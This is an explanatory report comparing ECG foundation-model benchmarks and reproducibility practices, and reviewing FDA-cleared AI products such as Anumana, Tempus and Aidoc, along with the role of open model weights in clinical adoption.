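Most of that gap comes from the length of signal each model can process. ST-MEM, ECG-JEPA and ECGFounder accept only ten seconds, but apnoea shows up as changes over minutes. The xECG network scored 0.853 without any pretraining, well ahead of the other three, and pretraining added 0.079. The paper also lists two older methods designed for apnoea that scored 0.946 and 0.981, both higher than xECG, although their developers may have tested them under different conditions.

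A similar problem lowered ECGFounder's average. It tied for first on PTB-XL, but its convolutional network compresses the signal so much that it loses the exact timing of each beat. The two heartbeat-location tasks account for 0.18 of the gap between its overall average and xECG's. A hospital that wants diagnoses from ten-second ECGs can ignore those two tasks, and should look at the individual scores instead of the average.

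The team also made the heartbeat tasks harder. Earlier studies count a beat as detected if the model places it within 150 milliseconds of the correct time. By that standard, xECG, ST-MEM and ECG-JEPA all scored above 0.99 on the half-hour recordings, so the team narrowed the window to 20 milliseconds to distinguish the models.

BenchECG includes some external validation, which the Oldenburg benchmark lacks. Models were trained to predict death using data from Brazilian patients, then tested on Boston patients. Within five years, 4.7% of the Brazilian patients and 36% of the Boston patients had died. Every model ranked patients' risk less accurately in Boston, though all stayed above 0.6 on the C-index. ST-MEM made the smallest errors when predicting age in new countries. No model was good at predicting abnormal blood tests from an ECG. The best average AUROC was 0.747, and AUROC exceeded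 0.8 only for a marker of heart failure.

The study has since appeared in npj Digital Medicine, according to a university press release, idw's *Innsbruck Research Team Develops High-Performance AI Model for Analyzing Electrocardiograms* (2026). The release describes xECG as among the most powerful ECG foundation models worldwide, but the 2025 preprint compared it with only three models from other developers.

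### Two models called ECG-JEPA

ECG-JEPA was one of the best models for reading adult ECGs in Oldenburg, but a model of that name came near the bottom in *Looking Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark from a team based mainly at the University of Calabria in Italy. Its F1 for detecting atrial fibrillation in small samples of CODE-15% was 0.67, compared with 0.97 for ECGFounder.

These results are compatible because the two teams tested different models, both called ECG-JEPA after the method they share. Oldenburg and Innsbruck used one by Sehun Kim, while the Calabria team used one by Kuba Weimann and Tim Conrad. The Calabria team got the Weimann and Conrad weights from the developers on request, so anyone repeating the comparison would have to ask as well. A reader who saw only the name in two rankings could easily conclude that ECG-JEPA is unreliable. For this reason, and because ECG-FM also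 has two versions, benchmarks should identify the exact weights file as well as the model's name.

### Why the rankings differ

Other disagreements between the benchmarks are real. ECG-FM came second in the Calabria benchmark, where the team froze every encoder and trained simple classifiers on the outputs. In the Oldenburg benchmark, it ranked fourth on adult ECGs after fine-tuning but did much worse with its encoder frozen. ST-MEM rarely beat a task-specific network in the Oldenburg benchmark, yet the Innsbruck team calls it the second-best model on BenchECG.

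| | Oldenburg | BenchECG | *Looking Beyond Accuracy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation models | Eight | xECG and three others | Four designs in six versions |
| Recordings | Short 12-lead ECGs | Short, half-hour, overnight and exercise ECGs, and pulse signals | Short 12-lead ECGs |
| Tasks | 26, including diagnoses, outcomes and patient characteristics | Ten, including locating heartbeats | Two diagnoses |
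| Training | Fine-tuned and frozen | Fine-tuned and linear probing | Frozen only |
| Overlap with pretraining data | Allowed | Barred | Allowed |
| Top model | ECG-CPC, built by the team | xECG, built by the team | ECGFounder |

ST-MEM rose because it was excellent at locating heartbeats, a task Oldenburg did not include. In Calabria, the team tried five kinds of classifier on ECG-FM's outputs, some more flexible than a linear probe, and reported the best, which may have helped ECG-FM. It may also have helped that both diagnoses are fairly common and that ECG-FM's pretraining data included three of the four test collections. But overlap cannot fully explain that ranking, because HuBERT-ECG did poorly even though its pretraining covered all four collections, and ECGFounder came first with none of them on its list of pretraining data.

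The Oldenburg and Innsbruck teams each built the model that won their own benchmark. This can happen without deliberate bias, because a team that thinks long recordings matter will build a model for them and also include them in its benchmark. Many of Oldenburg's Boston tasks come from that team's own earlier studies. Neither team tested the other's model, although BenchECG's rule would allow ECG-CPC. Both teams have published their weights and benchmark code, so a third group could run each winning model on the other team's benchmark.

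The teams also measured uncertainty differently. Al-Masud and colleagues resampled the test set to show how much a score depends on which patients are in it. Lunelli and colleagues repeated the training to show how much the score varies by chance from run to run. A careful test would do both. On PTB-XL, for example, the Innsbruck scores barely moved between runs, so a difference of 0.002 could count as statistically significant even if another group of patients might reverse it.

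None of the three benchmarks can show which pretraining method is best, because the models were pretrained on different data. *ECG-SSL* (2026) describes a benchmark designed to answer that question by comparing self-supervised methods under the same conditions on 1.2 million ECGs from 484,000 patients at nine centres in four countries.

### Two checks that need little more than the weights

The Calabria team tested whether encoders group ECGs by disease or by where they came from. It found each recording's ten nearest neighbours among the encoder's outputs and scored how well they matched the recording's source collection and diagnosis. Weimann and Conrad's ECG-JEPA scored a perfect 1.00 for the source but only 0.57 for atrial fibrillation. ECGFounder scored 0.72 for the source and 0.88 for atrial fibrillation. An encoder that separates hospitals so cleanly may lead a classifier to rely on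 equipment artefacts, such as the mains hum that Clifford warns about. An outsider who has the weights can run this check on ECGs from a few hospitals, even if the training data are private.

A second check is to compare the encoder with an untrained one. Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested five ECG pretraining methods in six settings and found that an encoder with random weights matched the best pretrained ones on many tasks. A random network still turns a signal into many different combinations of its values, and a linear layer can sometimes pick out enough of them to make a diagnosis. A good score on a linear probe, which is meant to measure what a model gained from pretraining, is therefore weaker evidence than it appears unless the tester also reports the random encoder's score. The BenchECG team used a different control, an unpretrained network in which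 it trained every layer. On PTB-XL, that network scored 0.891, compared with 0.867 for the linear probe of ST-MEM.

### Retraining the same code

Two models trained with the same code can differ more than their average scores suggest. Shkolnikov trained the same small network on PTB-XL 20 times, changing only the random starting weights. The average AUROC across 12 heart rhythms varied by 4.1 percentage points. For one group of fast or irregular rhythms, with 14 positive cases in the test set, it ranged from 0.766 to 0.969. An outsider who retrained this network and got 0.80 for that group would not have disproved a published 0.95. Developers could help prevent that mistake by reporting the range over several runs for each diagnosis.

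Shkolnikov also shows how to remove randomness from training. The program calculates the starting weights from a fixed formula, presents the training examples in a fixed order and uses only chip operations that give the same answer every time. Two runs on the same hardware produced identical weights, which anyone can confirm by comparing the files' digital fingerprints. With this method, an outsider could prove that a released model came from the released code and data. It would not make the score more trustworthy, because a fixed run can still score well by luck, and 14 patients are too few for a precise estimate.

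### What the PhysioNet Challenges require

The PhysioNet Challenges solve several of these problems by having the organisers check the models. Each year they set one unsolved medical problem, and about 100 teams, averaging four members, work on it for eight or nine months. Clifford, who has led the Challenges since 2015, describes the rules.

- The organisers score entries on test data that they never release, so no team can train on them.
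- A team may submit up to five entries in a trial phase and ten in the official one.
- It must hand over both the trained model and the code that trained it, and the organisers check that the code can be retrained to the same result.
- Training and testing must finish within a time limit.
- The team must write a four-page paper and defend its method at a meeting.

The limit on entries reduces how much teams can improve their scores by luck. Suppose a team submits many equally good models, and chance typically moves each score up or down by 0.01. The best of 15 would look about 0.017 better than it is, and the best of 1,000 about 0.032 better, which is more than the spread between the fine-tuned models on PTB-XL.

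The retraining rule addresses Clifford's complaint that posting only the trained model "significantly reduces the utility of any code". A hospital can test such a model on local patients, but it cannot correct a flaw in the training, add patients whom the original data left out or check whether the method works when repeated. Even the generous release from Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues in Montreal falls short of this standard, because most of the training ECGs are private and outsiders cannot repeat the original training.

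The Challenges also try to measure what matters to a health service. Unlike AUROC, the 2025 scoring took into account how many patients a regional health system in Brazil could send for a definitive blood test. Even a model that ranked patients well would gain little from flagging far more of them than the laboratory could handle.

Each PhysioNet Challenge covers only one problem, so it can't replace a benchmark with dozens of tasks, and developers of published foundation models don't have to enter. Clifford defends the time limit as a way to reward ideas over computing power, but it could exclude a model like ECG-FM if the organisers had to repeat its nine days of pretraining. Because the test data stay hidden, other researchers have to trust the organisers' scores. Anyone can rerun BenchECG, but Lunelli and colleagues acknowledge that future developers can tune their models to its public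 test recordings.

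## Products in clinics: adoption with and without open weights

A company can sell medical AI without releasing its weights or entering a public benchmark. In the United States, the product usually needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Several ECG algorithms have received clearance as finished commercial products, as have CT products that Aidoc built on its own closed foundation model. It is less clear whether open weights would bring medical AI to hospitals and patients that these companies do not serve.

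### ECG products for one condition at a time

Most AI devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) process. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale in its purpose, technology and test performance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA clears each device for a stated use. Anumana, which works with the Mayo Clinic, and Tempus, a Chicago company, have each obtained several of these clearances for ECG software.

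| Product | What it looks for | Cleared | FDA product code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anumana Low Ejection Fraction | Weak pumping of the heart | September 2023; new version July 2025 | QYE |
| Tempus ECG-AF | Risk of atrial fibrillation | June 2024 | SBQ |
| Tempus ECG-Low EF | Weak pumping of the heart | July 2025 | QYE |
| Anumana Cardiac Amyloidosis | Protein deposits in the heart muscle | April 2026 | SHP |
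| Tempus ECG-PH | High blood pressure in the lungs | August 2026 | SAT |

Anumana's first product, which the FDA cleared in 2023, is task-specific. To label the training data, Anumana paired Mayo Clinic ECGs with ultrasound scans made within two weeks and counted an ejection fraction of 40% or less as disease, according to clearance documents that the regulatory consultancy Innolitics reproduces. Medical Device Network reports more than 100,000 pairs.

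Tempus's records are less informative about whether its products use a foundation model. Medical Device Network reports that the company trained its ejection fraction model on more than 930,000 ECGs from over 170,000 people. Tempus's public summary for its atrial fibrillation product describes the technology only as "machine learning-based software". Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026) lists that product as a possible foundation model because Tempus has published research on transformer-based ECG models. This is weak evidence because, as Choi and colleagues also point out, a developer can train a transformer for a single task. Each Tempus product has one purpose, but the company could have built them all on one pretrained base without the records showing it.

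These companies also sell more than model weights. Tempus ECG-Low EF has no screen of its own. It receives ECG files from the hospital's existing record systems and sends its results back the same way, according to Innolitics. A hospital that downloaded an open model would have to build that connection itself.

### What trials of AI-read ECGs have shown

Anumana's first product grew out of research at Mayo Clinic, which had already run a randomised trial, called EAGLE, of an algorithm for detecting low ejection fraction. Yao and colleagues, who published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2021, assigned 120 primary care teams at 45 clinics and hospitals either to see the algorithm's results or to work as usual. The teams' patients included 22,641 adults who had an ECG and no known heart failure.

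Within 90 days, doctors newly diagnosed an ejection fraction of 50% or less in 2.1% of patients in the AI group and 1.6% in the other group, a difference of about five diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Only 49.6% of the patients whom the algorithm flagged in the AI group had an ultrasound, compared with 38.1% of similar patients in the other group, so much of the benefit depended on whether doctors acted on the result. The trial measured diagnoses and did not show that patients lived longer or felt better.

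The newer ARISE trial, which Choi and colleagues review, tested AI detection of STEMI, a type of heart attack that requires urgent treatment to reopen an artery. The trial had 43,234 participants, and patients in the AI group received treatment sooner. But the main comparison included only 137 emergency patients at one hospital, and the researchers designed the trial to measure time to treatment, not survival. Fewer patients in the AI group died of heart disease, though the researchers caution that the alerts may not be the reason.

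ARISE also reported that 99.9% of negative results were correct, which is less impressive given how few participants had a STEMI. If those 137 patients were most of the cases, a tool that never raised an alarm would have been right about 99.7% of the time. In a study of patients with suspected high-risk heart attacks but without the classic ECG signs, only 57% of an AI model's negative results correctly ruled out a blocked artery.

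Hospitals also have to consider whether a tool is worth its price. PROTEUS, a trial of AI-assisted stress ultrasound at 20 British hospitals, did not show that the AI was at least as good as usual care at selecting patients for an invasive heart test. Only 85 of the 2,341 participants had that test, too few for a firm answer. The trial's economists estimated that the software would be worth buying if it cost no more than about £35 per case. Public weights might lower the price of such a tool, but hospitals would still need evidence that it helps.

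### Aidoc: one closed model, eleven findings

Aidoc's software alerts staff to possible urgent problems in CT scans so that a radiologist can read those scans sooner. According to Innolitics, FDA first cleared a product built on the company's CARE foundation model in December 2024, for rib fractures. FDA cleared a tool for aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, in May 2025. In January 2026, it cleared a single product for eleven findings, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and pelvic fracture. FDA's letter clearing a product for four more findings is dated 26 March 2026, although Innolitics lists the clearance a month earlier.

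FDA cleared a version of CARE fine-tuned for particular findings, not the general-purpose model. Aidoc locked this version so that it could not change in use, and tested each finding separately. The summary that FDA (2026) published with the January clearance describes 280 test scans for each of 11 findings, about half of them positive. Many scans were used for several findings, so there were 1,769 in total. Three senior radiologists decided the correct answers. Aidoc had set a goal in advance of an AUROC above 0.95, and the results ranged from 0.974 for small bowel obstruction to 1.000 for spleen injury.

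The equivalence test compared the new product with the existing aortic dissection tool. The new product detects eleven conditions instead of one, but both products only send alerts. Radiologists still read every scan, and neither product moves a scan down the queue. This limited role made it easier for one model to gain clearance for many findings. A product that made the diagnosis itself would have needed a different comparison.

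Testing each finding separately can hide how often the whole product raises a false alarm. Aidoc reports that the software correctly left between 95.7% and 99.3% of negative scans unflagged, depending on the finding. If errors are independent across the eleven findings, multiplying these shares gives a 76% chance that a scan with none of the conditions gets no false flag, so about 24% of such scans would get at least one. The true figure would be lower if the same scans tend to cause several errors. Aidoc claims in its January 2026 announcement that the product raises roughly a tenth as many false alerts as the best single-condition tools, but its FDA summary contains no such comparison.

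The test was not fully external either, because Aidoc states that its test scans differed from the training scans "in time or center", so some may have come from hospitals that also supplied training data. The summary omits the training set's size and the network's design. Outsiders can measure the product's errors on their own patients, but they cannot examine CARE for a weakness that might affect all eleven findings.

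Hospitals use Aidoc's software despite this. The company says its platform has analysed more than 100 million patient cases, although that figure covers all the software on the platform. Aidoc also quotes an executive at the hospital group Mercy describing a rollout to all of Mercy's patients.

### How many cleared products use a foundation model?

FDA's public list of AI devices had about 1,600 entries in September 2026, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). In July 2025, FDA wrote on the list's page that it would "explore methods to identify and tag" devices that contain foundation models. Innolitics still described the tags as planned in May 2026, so there was no official count of devices with foundation models at that point.

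Innolitics made its own count of 14 devices, on evidence of very different quality:

- The public summaries of two devices, both from Aidoc, use the term "foundation model".
- Four more summaries mention a transformer or self-supervised learning.
- For the other eight, Innolitics relied on press releases, published research or the wide range of findings that a product detects.

The total could be too high or too low. It includes Paige Prostate, although Innolitics notes that it uses an older design than Virchow, Paige's foundation model for tissue slides. It leaves out Aidoc's aortic dissection tool, whose summary described it only as a deep learning algorithm, but Aidoc's summary for the eleven-finding product describes the same tool as fine-tuned from a foundation model. Innolitics thinks companies choose familiar wording to make equivalence easier to show and to reveal less to competitors.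 Innolitics sells advice on such submissions, so it has an interest in presenting the shift as large, but the aortic dissection records support its point about wording.

Fourteen devices would be less than 1% of the list, and five times as many would still be under 5%. The list goes back to 1995, so foundation models probably account for a larger share of recent clearances, but they are not yet the usual basis for products on sale. They have spread much faster in research papers.

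Two of the four devices in the middle group use body signals. Medicalgorithmics' DeepRhythmAI, which FDA cleared in May 2025, detects abnormal rhythms in ECGs with convolutional and transformer networks, though that design alone doesn't make it a foundation model. Apple's hypertension notification feature, which FDA cleared in September 2025, analyses optical pulse recordings. Apple developed its model by self-supervised learning on data from more than 86,000 people. Its summary doesn't call the model a foundation model, but the product shows that a company can take a model trained this way from research to consumers by itself. ECG foundation models are further behind. In October 2026, Choi and colleagues knew of no cardiac foundation model validated as a diagnostic device.

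### Who still depends on open weights?

These products show that clinics can adopt a model without open weights. Open weights have also not been enough to ensure adoption. Researchers have been able to download an ECG-FM encoder since 2024, but cleared ECG products still come from companies with their own data. Closed weights are therefore probably not the main obstacle, since open models would otherwise have reached clinics sooner.

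A hospital needs a vendor contract to use Anumana's algorithm. It could download an open model without one, but it would need staff to run and maintain the model, and the hospitals least able to pay a vendor may also be short of such staff. Open weights would help these hospitals most if a university, a health ministry or a cheaper supplier did the technical work for many of them.

Researchers who study rare diseases have a stronger case for open weights. A company needs enough customers to pay for a product, and an inherited rhythm disorder may offer very few. The Montreal team's work on long QT syndrome shows what a pretrained ECG model can do with 127 recordings. Companies do develop some products for uncommon diseases. For example, the FDA cleared Anumana's amyloidosis algorithm in April 2026. But researchers who study a disease that no company has addressed need a model they can fine-tune.

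Local testers can also adapt a model with open weights, whereas they can only test a closed product. Yu's team adapted and tested ECG-FM at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai. Bickmann and colleagues got poor scores from the same model in Münster, which was a useful warning for the hospital there. Both studies were research comparisons, however. A hospital that used an open ECG model in routine care and measured the effect on patients would provide much better evidence about adoption.

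To show that closed weights held back clinical use, someone would need to document a hospital that wanted a particular model but could not buy a suitable product or get the model's weights. The ECG model whose owners refused the Münster team's request to publish it comes close. The refusal kept the model out of a research platform, but there is no sign that the refusal stopped a clinical service.

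### From downloaded weights to a cleared product

A company that wants to build a detector for low ejection fraction on an open-weight model and sell it in the United States should first check the model's licence. ECG-FM's MIT licence allows commercial use, HuBERT-ECG's licence does not, and MedGemma's terms forbid clinical use without regulatory authorisation.

The company then has to define the intended use: which patients the software is for, which ECG machines it accepts and what a doctor should do after a positive result. Tempus, for example, states that its ejection fraction product does not replace other diagnostic tests. These choices determine which labels the company needs and which patients it should test the software on. With an open encoder, the company may need fewer labelled ECGs, but it still has to obtain them.

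After fine-tuning, the company must freeze the model and test it on patients it has not used in development, who should resemble the people doctors will screen. Choi and colleagues describe a study of amyloidosis screening in which stricter definitions of the disease raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.880 on matched test sets. In the general patient population, the models' AUROC was only 0.702 to 0.728.

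Each hospital should also check the alarm threshold on its own patients. Aidoc tested four alternatives to its default threshold. For appendicitis, the most sensitive one raised the share of cases detected from 97.9% to 99.3%, but it also raised the share of negative scans wrongly flagged from 2.2% to 11.5%. A hospital with few radiologists on duty might reasonably prefer the default.

For clearance, the company could try to show equivalence to Anumana's or Tempus's product. It would also need a quality management system, a process for reporting patient harm and, if the software can connect to the internet, a cybersecurity plan. Downloading the weights saves only a small part of the total cost, because pretraining a model of ECG-FM's size is fairly cheap. Collecting ultrasound-linked test data and preparing the submission would probably cost far more.

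FDA reviews a device at one point in time and generally requires a new submission for significant changes. Since 2022, US law has let makers include a predetermined change control plan in a submission, listing the changes they expect to make and how they will test them. If FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without another submission. The table combines FDA's records for the Tempus products with the database entries *K252970 BriefCase-Triage* and *K250652 ECG-AI Low Ejection Fraction (LEF) 12-Lead algorithm (1010)*.

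| Product | Days from submission to clearance | Authorised change plan |
|---|---|---|
| Aidoc, eleven CT findings | 112 | No |
| Anumana Low Ejection Fraction, 2025 version | 146 | Yes |
| Tempus ECG-Low EF | 180 | No |
| Tempus ECG-PH | 270 | Yes |

A company that builds on someone else's foundation model also faces the risk that the model's developer may change it. In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI (models that produce text or other content), FDA asked how device makers should detect and respond to such changes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the device maker would also have to evaluate the finished product, regardless of what the foundation model's developer had already tested.

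The paper suggests that developers could voluntarily file information about a foundation model with FDA, and device makers could then refer to that file with the developer's permission. This might help a company that built on the Montreal models, since the hospital could describe its private training data to FDA without publishing them. The paper matters more for a model like MedGemma than for an ECG classifier that only produces scores. For now, the filing system is only an idea. FDA states that the paper is neither guidance nor policy, and the comment period closed on 19 October. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that by early October FDA had already put AI guidance among its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

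Open weights make it easier for a device maker to control which version of a model its product uses. A model that runs on its developer's server can change without the device maker's knowledge, but a downloaded file stays the same until the maker replaces it. The maker should record exactly which file it used and keep checking the results after release, because the same weights can become less accurate when a hospital buys new ECG machines or starts screening healthier patients.
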